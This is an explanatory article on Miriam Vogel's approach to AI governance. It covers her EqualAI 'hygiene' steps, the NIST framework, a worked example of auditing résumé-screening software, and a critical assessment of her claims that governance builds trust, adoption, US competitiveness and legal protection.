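# Miriam Vogel on AI Governance, Public Trust and US Competitiveness

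## Who Miriam Vogel is and what responsible AI governance means

Miriam Vogel is an American lawyer and the president and chief executive of EqualAI, a US nonprofit that advises companies, policymakers and lawyers on how to control the artificial intelligence they build, buy or use. For about three years from April 2022, she also chaired the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the President and the White House on AI policy. Vogel argues that organisations that govern AI well earn the trust people need before they will use it, and that adoption and US leadership follow. She uses "govern" to mean following a set of management routines, most of which a compliance officer would recognise.

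Vogel came to AI through law and anti-discrimination work. In *Testimony of Miriam Vogel* (2021), she told a House task force on AI that she had led President Obama's Equal Pay Task Force. She then worked at the Justice Department under Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates, where she led the creation of training for federal law enforcement on implicit bias, which means generalisations about a group that a person applies without noticing. In *Policy and Practice with Miriam Vogel*, a 2024 interview for the podcast Pondering AI, she said she had also worked as an in-house counsel on technology and intellectual property. She saw bias in AI as "similar issues with similar solutions in this new medium". Her biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, also lists posts at the White House, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and the consultancy WestExec Advisors, and teaching at Georgetown's law school.

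EqualAI began work in 2018 to reduce unconscious bias in AI systems, and has since also taken up AI literacy and adoption. It trains senior executives through a certificate ("badge") programme that it launched with the World Economic Forum in 2021. It also runs courses for lawyers and workshops for Congress.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

NAIAC's legal basis is Section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The committee has no power to make rules. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), it functions "solely as an advisory body", and the Secretary of Commerce appoints its 9 to 35 unpaid members, usually for three years. It must report to the President and Congress at least once every three years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, runs it at a cost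 of about $750,000 a year plus two staff posts.

NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, a release of April 14, 2022, lists the committee's first members, with Vogel as chair and James Manyika of Google as vice chair. Going by the affiliations in the release, industry was the largest bloc, with 13 members, one short of a majority. Twelve of them worked for companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Anthropic, and the other led a software trade association. Seven members came from universities, and the remaining seven, including Vogel, came from nonprofits, think tanks and organised labour.

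NAIAC first met on May 4, 2022, at the Commerce Department. According to the department's *Commerce Department Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, Vogel used the meeting to set up the subcommittee on AI in law enforcement that the statute required. The members divided the rest of their first year's work among five groups: trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, international collaboration, and competitiveness.

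Readers of Vogel's interviews from these years should distinguish her views from the committee's. The charter forbids members to use their membership in personal statements unless they add that the views are their own. Vogel gave this disclaimer at the event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *The Future of AI* (2023), telling the audience that the panellists, all NAIAC members, spoke "in our own capacity". The pillars and steps described below are likewise the work of Vogel and EqualAI, not NAIAC.

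Vogel's term as chair probably ended around April 2025, a date inferred from its April 2022 start and three-year length. NIST (2025) still listed her as chair on the agenda for the January 28, 2025 meeting, but by late June a biography on the DC Bar's *Miriam Vogel* page described her as a former chair. Some later introductions, including one in November 2025, are out of date in calling her the chair. As of July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings or current members.

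### From five pillars to "AI hygiene"

For Vogel, responsible AI governance covers the rules, named owners, tests and records an organisation uses to control its AI. She usually compares it to cybersecurity. About twenty years ago, most companies saw no need for a security plan, and many learned they needed one only after an attack. Vogel thinks AI is at that stage now, and that nearly every company is an "AI company" whether or not it knows it. Her advice is therefore aimed at banks and retailers as much as at the firms that build the models.

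In 2021 Vogel's main worry was bias. Her working thesis was that it can enter an AI system wherever a human makes a choice: in picking the problem, designing the system, collecting the data, developing it and testing it. The EqualAI Framework that Vogel presented to the House task force answered with five "pillars":

1. **Invest in the pipeline.** Widen the range of people who learn to code and go on to build AI, starting in schools.
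2. **Hire and promote with your values.** Train managers to recognise implicit bias, and check any AI used in hiring, evaluation, promotion or dismissal. Interview a diverse panel of candidates, keep humans in the decision, and probe the software with invented personas.
3. **Evaluate your data.** Establish how representative the data set is, whether the model accounts for biases, how accurate its predictions are, and for whom the system could fail.
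4. **Test your AI.** Audit routinely and investigate outlying results.
5. **Redefine the team.** Before release, have the product tested by and for the people whom the design team and the data leave out.

Under the testing pillar, a company should decide which values and biases it will test for, at which stages of development, and how often. It should also document the findings and name one person who is ultimately responsible for the testing. These steps have lasted longer than the other pillars. Firth-Butterfield and Vogel (2022), in *5 ways to avoid artificial intelligence bias with 'responsible AI'*, used the phrase "good AI hygiene" for routine testing alone. A year later, in an interview for Washington AI Network's *Episode 2* (2023), Vogel widened the phrase to cover "five things you need to do" with any AI in a pivotal role. She had named three of them, a framework, an accountable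 executive and documentation, when the conversation turned to how to define AI.

All five appear in Vogel's interview for *Building trust in AI systems and AI systems that deserve our trust* (2025), a podcast from the executive-search firm Heidrick & Struggles: adopting a framework; making someone in the C-suite (the top tier of executives) accountable; setting up a clear process and communicating it across the company; documenting what was tested and when; and auditing repeatedly. She did not use the word "hygiene" there. But the list begins the same way as the 2023 one, and in the Pondering AI interview she had used the word for the accountable owner and the documentation, so it is fair to treat them as one list.

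The five steps omit the pipeline and the make-up of the team, the parts of the 2021 programme that concern who builds AI. Those parts required the most of employers. Without them the list is easier to adopt, because a company can carry out every step with its existing workforce. Vogel has continued to argue for diverse teams elsewhere, and the documentation step keeps one question from the data pillar, "for whom could this fail?" She credits it to Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for writing about harmful algorithms.

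### The NIST framework as a common base

For the first step, choosing a framework, Vogel nearly always recommends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in January 2023. Congress instructed NIST to produce it in the same legislation that created NAIAC. The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers a system's purpose and the people it affects, Measure covers testing and tracking risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. A companion playbook suggests actions under each function. NIST suggests checking that a company's risk policies cover AI it has bought as well as AI it has made, which matters a good deal for firms that build no AI themselves.

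Vogel's case for the NIST framework is practical. It is "law agnostic", meaning that a company can use it in any jurisdiction, and it can be used by organisations of any industry, size or stage of development. NIST published each draft for comment, which Vogel told the Brookings audience had produced deep trust in the result. She told the Washington AI Network that it was one of the most applauded government documents she had seen in several decades. She is not an impartial judge, because she moderated a panel at one of NIST's drafting workshops and the agency supported the committee she chaired. EqualAI has also built a free impact-assessment questionnaire based on the framework.

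In Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023), Vogel said that the framework takes a company much of the way towards putting governance into practice, "but not all of the way". A company can accept all four functions and still not know who should do what day to day. The remaining hygiene steps are meant to settle that.

### A worked example: screening job applicants

Suppose a retailer buys software that scores résumés and passes the top fifth to its recruiters. The retailer is invented; the steps are Vogel's.

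Senior managers may first have to find out that their company uses AI. In the Heidrick & Struggles interview, Vogel cited an unnamed survey in which 82% of human-resources professionals said they used AI in their systems, while 52% of chief legal officers and only 17% of chief executives thought so. Her standing advice to any company that believes it uses no AI is therefore to ask its HR department.

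Once the retailer has found the software, it applies its framework. It writes down what the tool is for (for example, only ranking applicants for shop-floor jobs), what level of risk is acceptable, and what test result would stop the launch. Vogel calls these last choices "go no-go decisions". The NIST guidance, as she describes it, starts with whether AI is the right solution at all, and a retailer with forty applicants a year might reasonably decide that it isn't.

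Next, one executive takes responsibility. Vogel insists that this cannot be someone at the IT help desk, because the questions will be about budgets and priorities. According to Axios, the companies in EqualAI's programme favoured a single senior executive whom a committee holds to account. For the retailer, that might be the head of HR or the general counsel. In the Pondering AI interview, Vogel warned companies against relying on somebody else's tests, so the retailer should not leave the job to the vendor that sold it the tool.

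The process step covers everyone below that executive. Recruiters need to know that they may overrule a score, where to report a strange one, and that reporting it is safe. Firth-Butterfield and Vogel suggested a short mandatory questionnaire before any launch, with poor answers going to an ethics committee. Vogel favors telling the whole company because she sees employees and customers as the "front lines", who will usually encounter a fault first.

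Documentation then records what the retailer tested, when, on which groups, and how it defined its terms. It should also state the gaps in the data behind the tool. If the vendor trained the software on the résumés of past hires, and those were mostly young men, the next person who handles the system needs to know that. The 2021 testimony links to a news report of this kind of failure, a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it showed bias against women.

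Finally, the retailer audits the software. It can submit pairs of invented résumés that match in every qualification and differ in one respect, such as the name, the graduation year or a gap for medical treatment, and check whether the scores differ. This tests only the differences someone thought to vary, so the retailer should also compare how often real applicants from different groups get through. It then repeats the audit on a fixed schedule. Vogel's reason is that AI "constantly iterates and learns new patterns". This is imprecise, since many systems stay fixed until the vendor updates them. Repeat audits are still justified, because vendors do update their systems, and the applicants and jobs change too.

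None of Vogel's lists says how large a gap in scores is too large or sets a minimum sample size. The 2025 version also doesn't require anyone outside the company to see the results, whereas in 2021 Vogel wanted routine external audits with public findings. This may be because the later list is advice to companies, while the earlier one was addressed to lawmakers. Still, a retailer that set itself a lenient standard could complete all five steps and keep a biased tool.

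### The book and the board playbook

Vogel shares credit for two later publications that extend the method. She wrote *Governing the Machine*, published in October 2025, with Ray Eitel-Porter, who formerly led the responsible AI practice at the consultancy Accenture, and Paul Dongha, who directs responsible AI at the British bank NatWest. *New book urges stronger AI governance for business leaders* (Hipolito, 2025) describes the book as a synthesis of several existing risk models that companies can adapt to their own level of experience. The hygiene steps tell a company how to organise its checks, and the book's main addition is a list of nine areas of risk to look for. Four concern the system's decisions: whether they are accurate, treat groups fairly and can be explained, and who answers for them. Three concern information: personal privacy, security against attack, and the protection of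 confidential material and intellectual property. The last two are the effects on workers and on the environment.

Bias is now one of nine headings for the retailer, which would also have to ask where the applicants' personal data goes and whether anyone can explain a rejection.

EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) adds board oversight above the accountable executive. Directors are to ensure that the company inventories its AI, including unauthorised uses, and to classify each use by risk. The playbook lists résumé screening as a common internal use and employment decisions as potentially high risk. Directors then choose a governance structure, such as an existing committee, a new one or a chief AI officer, and check that policies exist under NIST's four functions. These include policies for third-party systems and for retiring a system safely, a stage the five steps do not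 mention. Finally, the playbook calls for training both directors and staff.

The survey figures that EqualAI collects suggest that few boards are close to this. Only 23% of boards in a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors had audited where their company used AI. By another count in the playbook, 36% had adopted a formal AI governance framework and 6% had set metrics for management to report. The playbook is also partly promotional, since each of its four steps comes with a note recommending an EqualAI tool or programme. It is not Vogel's work alone. WilmerHale's *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a client alert, highlights the contribution of two of the law firm's partners, Jessica Lewis and Joshua Geltzer.

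When an interviewer for Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI's President & CEO Miriam Vogel* asked for a real organisation that had benefited from responsible AI governance, Vogel described a company that had named an owner for each AI system and agreed how to escalate problems before deploying at scale. After a competitor had a public incident, the company could quickly answer its board, investors and regulators. Vogel did not name either company or identify the incident, so outsiders cannot check how much the preparation helped.

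## The argument that governance builds trust, adoption and US leadership

Vogel wants more people to use AI. "Our end goal is pro-adoption," she told Heidrick & Struggles in 2025. The steps of AI hygiene are a means to that end, and her reasoning from one to the other has four premises:

1. People avoid AI that they distrust.
2. Governance earns trust, provided that it is real and that people hear about it.
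3. Trust brings adoption, and adoption brings productivity and returns.
4. Products that people trust will keep the United States ahead of China.

Vogel tends to present her claims about trust, adoption and US leadership together in a few sentences. They should be assessed separately because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### People avoid AI they distrust

"People will not use it if they're not trusting it," Vogel said in a November 2025 interview, quoted in Washington AI Network's *Miriam Vogel Discusses New Book ‘Governing the Machine’*. She made the same argument that month on a panel transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rules of AI* (2025), saying that nobody would get into a car without believing that it met common standards and had brakes and airbags. As evidence of distrust, she cited a Pew survey that she said showed half of Americans were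 more afraid of AI than excited about it.

More recent polling also shows unease. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. This question about pace measures distrust only loosely, because someone can think the industry is moving too fast and still trust the chatbot on their phone.

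Yet many people use AI. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a two-year study by the polling firm Gallup and two partners, in which 28% of US employees said they used AI at least weekly. The study did not question the same people as the poll on pace, but some of the people who are worried almost certainly use AI.

Taken literally, then, the premise is false. One reason is that people often don't choose to use AI. Vogel told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that most people don't realise how many times a day they use it. People can't avoid AI out of distrust if they don't know it is there. A job applicant also has no say when an employer screens résumés with software. The car comparison has a similar weakness. Americans bought cars by the million for decades before federal law required seat belts or airbags. They put up with the danger because cars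 were useful, and many people may be treating AI the same way.

A weaker version of the argument, that distrust limits what people will use AI for, is more plausible. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, said on the same panel that cybersecurity teams hesitate to use AI in their defences because the tools are not yet secure. These teams understand the technology, and better governance might remove their reason for holding back. In Labow's poll, only 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. That also fits the weaker version, although some of the others may not have needed the help.

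### Governance earns trust when it is real and people know about it

In her 2023 Washington AI Network interview, Vogel described trust in AI as a "two-part process" in which people must be able to trust the technology and "it also needs to deserve our trust". People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Whether it does depends on how well it works, for whom, and who is accountable for its failures.

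*The One Thing Most People Are Missing About AI*, a Thrive Global excerpt from the book Vogel co-wrote, describes a case in which people trusted a system too much. Washington DC's public schools used an algorithm to rate teachers. It marked down Sarah Wysocki, whom her principal and pupils' parents admired, because her pupils' test scores had not risen as expected. Some of the earlier scores may have been improperly inflated, which the algorithm could not detect. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a sound tool because nobody has told them how well it works.

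Governance is meant to correct both mistakes. Testing shows whether a system deserves trust, and disclosure lets other people know. At a minimum, Vogel wants companies to state what a system is for and whom it can and cannot see or hear. She told Partnership on AI that most consumers and business leaders don't ask for governance as such but "respond to its signals", including transparency, accountability and a plan for when things go wrong.

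However, companies can profess a commitment to trustworthy AI without acting on it. At the April 2023 Brookings Institution panel, Susan Gonzales, a fellow NAIAC member speaking for herself, complained about company leaders who professed such a commitment a week after they had "decimated their ethical AI departments". Vogel told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the more audacious a vendor's claim, such as a promise of bias-free software, the more it should worry a buyer. When her 2023 interviewer asked how a job applicant could tell which companies followed good practice, Vogel answered that seals of approval would come "eventually". Until they do, outsiders will struggle to tell which products are well governed and which are only advertised that way, and a careful company may get little reward for its extra expense.

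Employees can see more than customers can, so trust should be easier to earn inside a company. Edelman (2026), a survey of employees in several countries by the communications firm, suggests that managers overestimate how well they earn it. In the survey, 79% of executives said that management always tells employees the truth, compared with 46% of staff below management level. Among employees who had been through at least one good workplace change, 67% partly credited being able to adapt on their own terms, with guidance, time to plan, chances to learn and someone to hear their concerns. Vogel means something similar when she tells companies to invite employees "on this journey". The survey covered layoffs and mergers as well as AI, though AI was the most common change.

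This premise is also in tension with Vogel's goal. Honest testing will sometimes show that a system does not deserve trust, and the right response is then to use it less or drop it. The book treats unpredictability as an inherent feature of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and one that companies have to manage. Governance that works should therefore lower adoption in some cases.

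### Trust brings adoption and returns

By late 2025, many news stories described companies that had spent heavily on AI and seen little return. Vogel told the Council on Foreign Relations audience, "I firmly believe that it's because we don't have enough governance in place." She said that when governance is clear, people trust that a tool is safe and won't get them into trouble, and they know when and how to use it. In her view, they then use it, which improves productivity and returns. In the Washington AI Network interview that month, she called governance "an accelerant for innovation".

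This makes sense for a single employee. Someone who doesn't know whether she may paste a client's contract into a chatbot will probably avoid the chatbot or use it in secret, and a clear rule would help in both cases.

Vogel's main evidence about whole companies is a 2025 McKinsey poll. As she described it, adoption of AI governance by the chief executive was among the strongest indicators of a high return on generative AI. This is a correlation, and there are other ways to explain it. Chief executives who take an interest in AI governance probably take an interest in AI generally, and give it money and good staff. The profit may also come before the governance, since a company that already makes money from AI has more to protect and more to spend on protecting it. EqualAI's experience can't show whether governance raises returns because, as Vogel acknowledged, the companies it works with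 are "self-selected".

A better test would introduce governance in some divisions of a company before others, then compare use and profit. Vogel cites no such test. Her evidence shows that governance and good returns go together, but not whether governance causes them.

Other figures Vogel quoted at the same event count against a strong version of the claim. She said that in some surveys 80 to 90% of companies reported using AI, while in some only 11% had controls or a framework in place. She cited these figures to show how far governance lags behind adoption, but if they are roughly right, most companies adopted AI without governance.

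Vogel could reply that when a company buys AI tools, its employees don't necessarily use them. She told Heidrick & Struggles that there is a "huge gap" between what companies invest in and what their people use, and that many executives have no interest in using the tools. The reply is fair and fits the study Chalfant described, in which most employees did not use AI even once a week, but the gap has explanations other than distrust.

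One explanation is habit. Swami Sivasubramanian, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, told the Brookings audience that developers worked 57% faster with Amazon's coding assistant but that many still resisted turning it on, which he attributed to human nature. The 57% figure is a vendor's claim about its own product, but a vendor wouldn't want to exaggerate the resistance. Another explanation is that the gains are narrow. Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they save time on searches and writing, but that most notice no difference in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think. Saving a few minutes on an email doesn't necessarily improve a company's financial results.

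Comparisons between AI users and non-users also need care. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reported that US employees who use AI describe gains in speed and creativity but are also more likely to hold good jobs already. Some of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore come from having a good job.

Lack of training is another possible cause, and Vogel would count it as a failure of governance. At the Council on Foreign Relations, she described governance as including executive ownership, budgets, an inventory of AI systems and staff education. Under a definition that broad, almost any well-run AI project counts as well governed and almost any failure counts as a lack of governance, so the claim becomes very hard to refute. A narrower claim, that named owners, tests and records raise returns, would be more useful to companies, but McKinsey's correlation, as Vogel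 reports it, does not isolate those practices.

### Four business reasons

Vogel's pitch to companies goes beyond returns. At Brookings, speaking for EqualAI rather than NAIAC, she gave four reasons to care about responsible AI: employees, litigation, a wider customer base and brand trust. Two years later, she gave Heidrick & Struggles much the same list but put litigation last, for anyone the other three reasons had not persuaded.

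**Employees.** Vogel argues that governance helps a company keep its employees, because people don't want to take part in harmful AI. In the Edelman survey, 83% of employees with a positive overall experience of workplace change wanted to stay for many years, against 51% of those with a negative one. This too is an association, and it concerns workplace change in general. Employees may also worry less about whether their employer's AI is responsible than about losing their jobs, which 77% feared would happen because of causes such as automation, offshoring or tariffs. Auditing a hiring tool doesn't address that fear. Vogel partly recognises this, and has said companies miss an opportunity when they talk about layoffs without saying what they are doing for their staff.

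Vogel's figures for the growth in litigation are inconsistent. In August 2023 she spoke of "a hundred times increase in the last year", prefaced by "I think". In 2025 she twice gave a sixfold increase over six years, or about 35% a year. If those six years include the year of the hundredfold increase, cases must have fallen by about 94% over the rest of the period.

The two figures might count different things. Suits over generative AI were rare before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so a small number could have multiplied quickly. But Vogel didn't define an AI case or name a source in either the 2023 interview or the Heidrick & Struggles one. The sixfold figure is more believable, but a company shouldn't base a budget on it without a published count to support it.

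Other statistics she cites in speech also vary. She had said that 17% of chief executives knew of AI in their HR systems, but by November 2025 she was giving the figure as about 69%, apparently from the same survey, which she now attributed to the law firm Littler.

Even an accurate growth rate would not measure the risk to any one company, because the number of companies using AI has also grown. Vogel also said the case law so far is largely about intellectual property, which is a bigger problem for AI developers than for a retailer that uses AI to screen résumés. She expects case law in other areas to follow.

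Vogel also argues that governance can widen a company's customer base. Her example is Nikon, which released a camera that misread Asian eyes as closed. "You've lost an entire continent," she said in 2023, along with anyone elsewhere who has similar features or has heard about the flaw. She suggested that Nikon either had nobody Asian on the team or didn't think to test. The first explanation is unlikely, because Nikon is a Japanese company. A team can apparently miss a fault that affects people like its own members, so even a diverse team needs to test its product. Vogel's claim about lost customers is rhetorical, as she gave no sales figures. Still, this is perhaps the most solid of her four reasons, because a product that fails for fewer people is better even if nobody has heard of its governance.

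**Brand trust.** Vogel said the bottom line is that companies must build trustworthy AI because otherwise people "won't buy it". The book excerpt describes how Apple disabled an AI news feature in early 2025 after it invented a headline and attributed it to the BBC. The incident shows how quickly an AI error can become associated with a famous brand, but it is weaker evidence that customers leave, because a company can be embarrassed without losing sales.

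### Competition with China

Vogel applies the argument about brands to countries. In November 2025 she said that China is "on our heels", but that US innovators have been "trusted for years" and must keep that trust. The host's notes to the episode, Washington AI Network's *Miriam Vogel on “Governing the Machine,” AI Trust, Governance and Global Competition* (2025), state more strongly that trust, not speed, will determine AI's winners.

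If American companies have been trusted for years while only a small minority have AI controls, governance can't have created their reputation, which must come from something else, such as products that worked. Governance may still help to preserve that reputation.

Others explain US leadership differently. At Brookings, Sivasubramanian listed talent, computing power and data as what will matter most as models grow. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes the second Trump administration as wanting American models, running on American hardware, to do as much of the world's AI work as possible. On this theory, the US leads by spreading its chips and models, because other countries' reliance on them gives Washington leverage. The administration has dropped the earlier effort to win governance commitments from companies.

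Price and openness matter too. Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A company in Jakarta that does this doesn't have to send its data to China, which removes one of the main reasons to pay more for a trusted American supplier. It would still have to worry about hidden flaws or slanted answers. Trust probably matters most in hospitals, banks and governments, where failures are expensive, and much less in routine work, where a cheap, adequate model will do.

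Trust may also matter less outside the West. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern overall across 37 countries, though worry was high in Western ones. If worried buyers pay most for reassurance, America's advantage from trust is greatest among its allies and smallest in the markets where Chinese companies have the most room to grow.

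Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state magazine, also holds that "safety and innovation must advance together", so the argument is not exclusively American. Neither a sentence in a state magazine nor an American company's statement of principles proves that a product is safe. Buyers who hear both will need an independent way to check them.

The American public seems to care more about AI governance, Vogel's method for securing US leadership, than about the race to lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

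### Do rules slow innovation?

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, made the opposing case to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024, according to the transcript in *Joint Hearing on “Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth”* (Miller, 2024). Thierer argued that AI could add trillions of dollars to the world economy, that US companies were ahead, and that China intended to lead by 2030. If "fear-based policies" hold back American development, he said, "then China wins". He wanted Congress to impose a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes. Meanwhile, existing agencies would review their current rules, and Congress would fill any gaps with targeted remedies. He thus objected to writing rules before anyone knows what they are for, but left room for rules later. Another witness,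 the hospital doctor Brian Miller, compared overregulating AI now to putting airbags in cars in 1920.

Vogel did not testify, but she addressed this kind of objection in the Pondering AI interview of the same year. She called regulation a tool and conceded that it can be "onerous" and "overbearing", but said that at its best it builds trust, makes clear what everyone expects and spurs innovation. She gave the example of air travel, where passengers board because they believe that shared standards will keep their plane from hitting another. Ayanna Howard, a NAIAC member and dean of engineering at Ohio State University who testified alongside Thierer, similarly said that policy builds trust by setting expectations and consequences that apply to everybody, although some companies will ignore the rules and pay the fines.

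Thierer and Vogel disagree less than it seems. Most of Vogel's argument concerns what companies should do voluntarily, and a moratorium on new laws would not stop a retailer from auditing its software. Thierer's objection applies once governance becomes compulsory. The best reason to make some of it compulsory is that any company can call its AI trustworthy, and penalties for false or missing information would make that claim more credible.

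Some rules would slow innovation more than others. Requiring every developer to get a licence before release could keep small companies out of the market, as Thierer fears. Requiring companies to publish what they tested, and on whom, would cost far less and give buyers information they could check. In his spoken testimony, Thierer did not estimate what either kind of rule would cost, and Vogel has not estimated how much trust either would build.

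## Federal law, existing law and voluntary frameworks

Vogel does not expect companies to govern AI well without legal pressure. She wants courts and agencies to apply existing laws, Congress to fill the gaps, and companies to act voluntarily in the meantime. Her emphasis has changed since 2021, when she brought Congress a list of requests. By 2026 she was saying that most regulation would happen in court.

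### Applying the laws already on the books

At the April 2023 Brookings Institution panel, Alan Raul of the law firm Sidley Austin asked whether anyone was compiling the concrete harms that AI causes, since nobody can write good rules without knowing them. Vogel, speaking for EqualAI and not for NAIAC, said that many of the issues were familiar. She suggested sorting the harms by the law that might already cover them: product liability, contract, civil rights or the Constitution. Where a current law applies, government should make that clear, and new regulation would cover the rest. Some of this sorting takes legal work. For instance, a company whose AI supplier fails to meet its obligations needs to know whether the failure is a "material breach", one serious enough to justify ending the contract.

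Vogel gave her best example in her 2023 interview with the Washington AI Network. She said developers have mostly trained speech-recognition software on deeper voices and certain dialects of English, so it recognizes other people's speech less accurately. Suppose an employer uses such software to score recorded interviews, and one applicant has a speech impediment. The software transcribes her answers incorrectly, she gets a low score for things she never said, and no recruiter listens to the recording. The employer may have violated the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which Vogel says applies equally whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

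By Vogel's account, federal agencies had already warned employers about this. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, started an AI initiative and held hearings. In 2022 it and the Justice Department stated that their civil rights powers extended to AI. The Justice Department said it would enforce those laws whether or not an employer intended the discrimination or knew about it. That matters in the speech case, where the employer probably didn't know.

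Vogel also pointed to a 2022 settlement between the Justice Department and Meta over housing advertisements, and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false claims about what AI products can do. The Meta settlement is her most persuasive example because the government enforced existing law against a large technology company rather than only issuing a warning.

Her example shows a weakness in existing law. The rejected applicant is unlikely to learn that the software misheard her, so she has no reason to seek the remedy the ADA provides. Agency warnings also depend on officials' willingness to act on them, and a new administration can lose interest even if the statute doesn't change.

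Vogel said in 2023 that judges without training in AI were reaching conflicting decisions, which left companies unsure what to do, and she wanted judges to have more support. In 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, she raised the unsettled question of whether AI is a product or a service. The answer affects how easily an injured person can win damages, because someone hurt by a defective product can often win without proving that the maker was careless, while someone suing over a bad service usually has to prove carelessness.

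Another member of the Brookings audience asked whether the committee had discussed repealing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The questioner argued that it was blocking the ordinary liability rules that would otherwise deal with AI's harms. Vogel replied that the committee had not discussed repeal, because NAIAC advises the President and repeal is a matter for Congress. She did not give her own view, but her approach needs one, because anyone who wants to rely on existing liability law has to decide which exemptions to keep.

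Vogel told the Council on Foreign Relations audience to watch courthouses as well as state legislatures, because "that's where most of this will play out." The same month, she told the Washington AI Network that she expected AI litigation to double or triple within a year. In *Interview Only w/ Miriam Vogel & Anne Neuberger* (2026), from political journalist Chuck Todd's podcast, the Chuck ToddCast, she predicted that consumer-protection and contract cases would increasingly decide who is liable when AI fails.

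Vogel's advice to companies follows from this forecast. In EqualAI's board playbook she calls governance "a legal and business imperative", and she told Partnership on AI that strong, well-communicated governance is the best defence as lawsuits and regulation increase. It can be, if the company acts on what it finds. A retailer that tested its hiring software, fixed the problems and kept the records is in a much better position than one with nothing to show a judge. But a retailer that found a bias, wrote it down and launched the software anyway could lose its case because of those records.

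### What Vogel asked of Congress

Vogel's 2021 testimony to the House task force went well beyond existing law. Some of her requests were for money, including funds for teachers to learn and teach coding, and tax breaks for companies that retrain their staff. Five others concerned how AI is governed:

- Congress should require AI systems in pivotal functions to be auditable, so that outsiders can query them with real or invented cases.
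- It should specify what sellers of data sets must disclose about them, much as food sellers must provide nutrition labels. The labels would help buyers see which groups of people the data leaves out.
- It should collect companies' high-level AI governance plans, with the name of a responsible person, perhaps through routine filings to bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.
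- It should clarify that the laws against employment discrimination apply equally to recommendations that AI makes or supports.
- The public should have something like the "AI bill of rights" that Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, of the White House science office, had proposed a week earlier. People would learn when AI was influencing a decision about their civil rights, and when nobody had audited the system for bias. Those it harmed would have some recourse.

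Auditability would help the applicant with the speech impediment most. She can't examine the employer's software, but a university laboratory or a disability charity could test it on a few hundred recordings and publish the error rates. Vogel supported a mandate for systems to be *auditable*, but described routine external audits with public results as something people should expect. Under that wording, a system could meet the mandate and go for years without anyone auditing it.

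The filing requirement would achieve less, though it would also cost companies less. A governance plan describes what a company intends to do, so it wouldn't show a regulator how often the software fails, but the regulator would at least know whom to contact. The request on employment law would add to the statement by the EEOC and the Justice Department, even if it seems redundant, because a statute is harder to withdraw.

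Vogel attached no penalties to these requests and proposed no pass mark for audits. Testimony, unlike a draft bill, normally omits such details. In her 2021 programme, she therefore specified who should be able to examine an AI system but not what should happen when they find something wrong.

By 2023 she was also backing a National AI Research Resource, a proposal for the federal government to support AI research outside the leading companies, with test beds for academics and others. She told the Washington AI Network that industry had taken the lead in AI without the government support that had helped earlier technologies develop. She welcomed a recent House bill on the subject from Jay Obernolte, Don Beyer and other members. NAIAC had separately endorsed the idea in its first-year report.

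Vogel put the cost at $2.6 billion over five years and repeated a comparison that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made to NAIAC. Britain had just announced £900 million for computing power and £100 million for "sovereign" AI. Scaled to the US economy, that would be $9.9 billion. The scaling is about right, since the US economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, but the comparison doesn't account for any difference in the number of years the two plans cover.

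The research resource is a spending programme and would not require companies to do anything. Its connection to governance is indirect: outside audits need independent people with the skill and computing power to do them, and many of the people who now have both work for the companies they would be auditing.

### Voluntary commitments and the executive order

In July 2023 seven technology companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration to reduce the risks of AI. Vogel welcomed them a month later but called them "just a start". Her main reason was that the companies had promised safety checks on more powerful future systems, with national security and personal safety in mind, while AI already in use could wrongly deny somebody a job, a loan or a correct diagnosis.

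The commitments also covered only seven developers, not companies that use AI, such as a bank assessing borrowers. Vogel recommended governance frameworks for everyone else because "we don't have time to wait" for new laws. Reggie Townsend, a NAIAC member who runs data ethics at the software company SAS, had similarly described company principles at Brookings as almost a stopgap until governments act.

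Vogel wanted the NIST framework to become more than a stopgap. When an interviewer asked her in 2023 what Washington would do first, she admitted a bias towards using what already existed. She said policymakers were working out how to make the framework's practices standard within the federal government or in international agreements. She mentioned possible bills and letters to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate.

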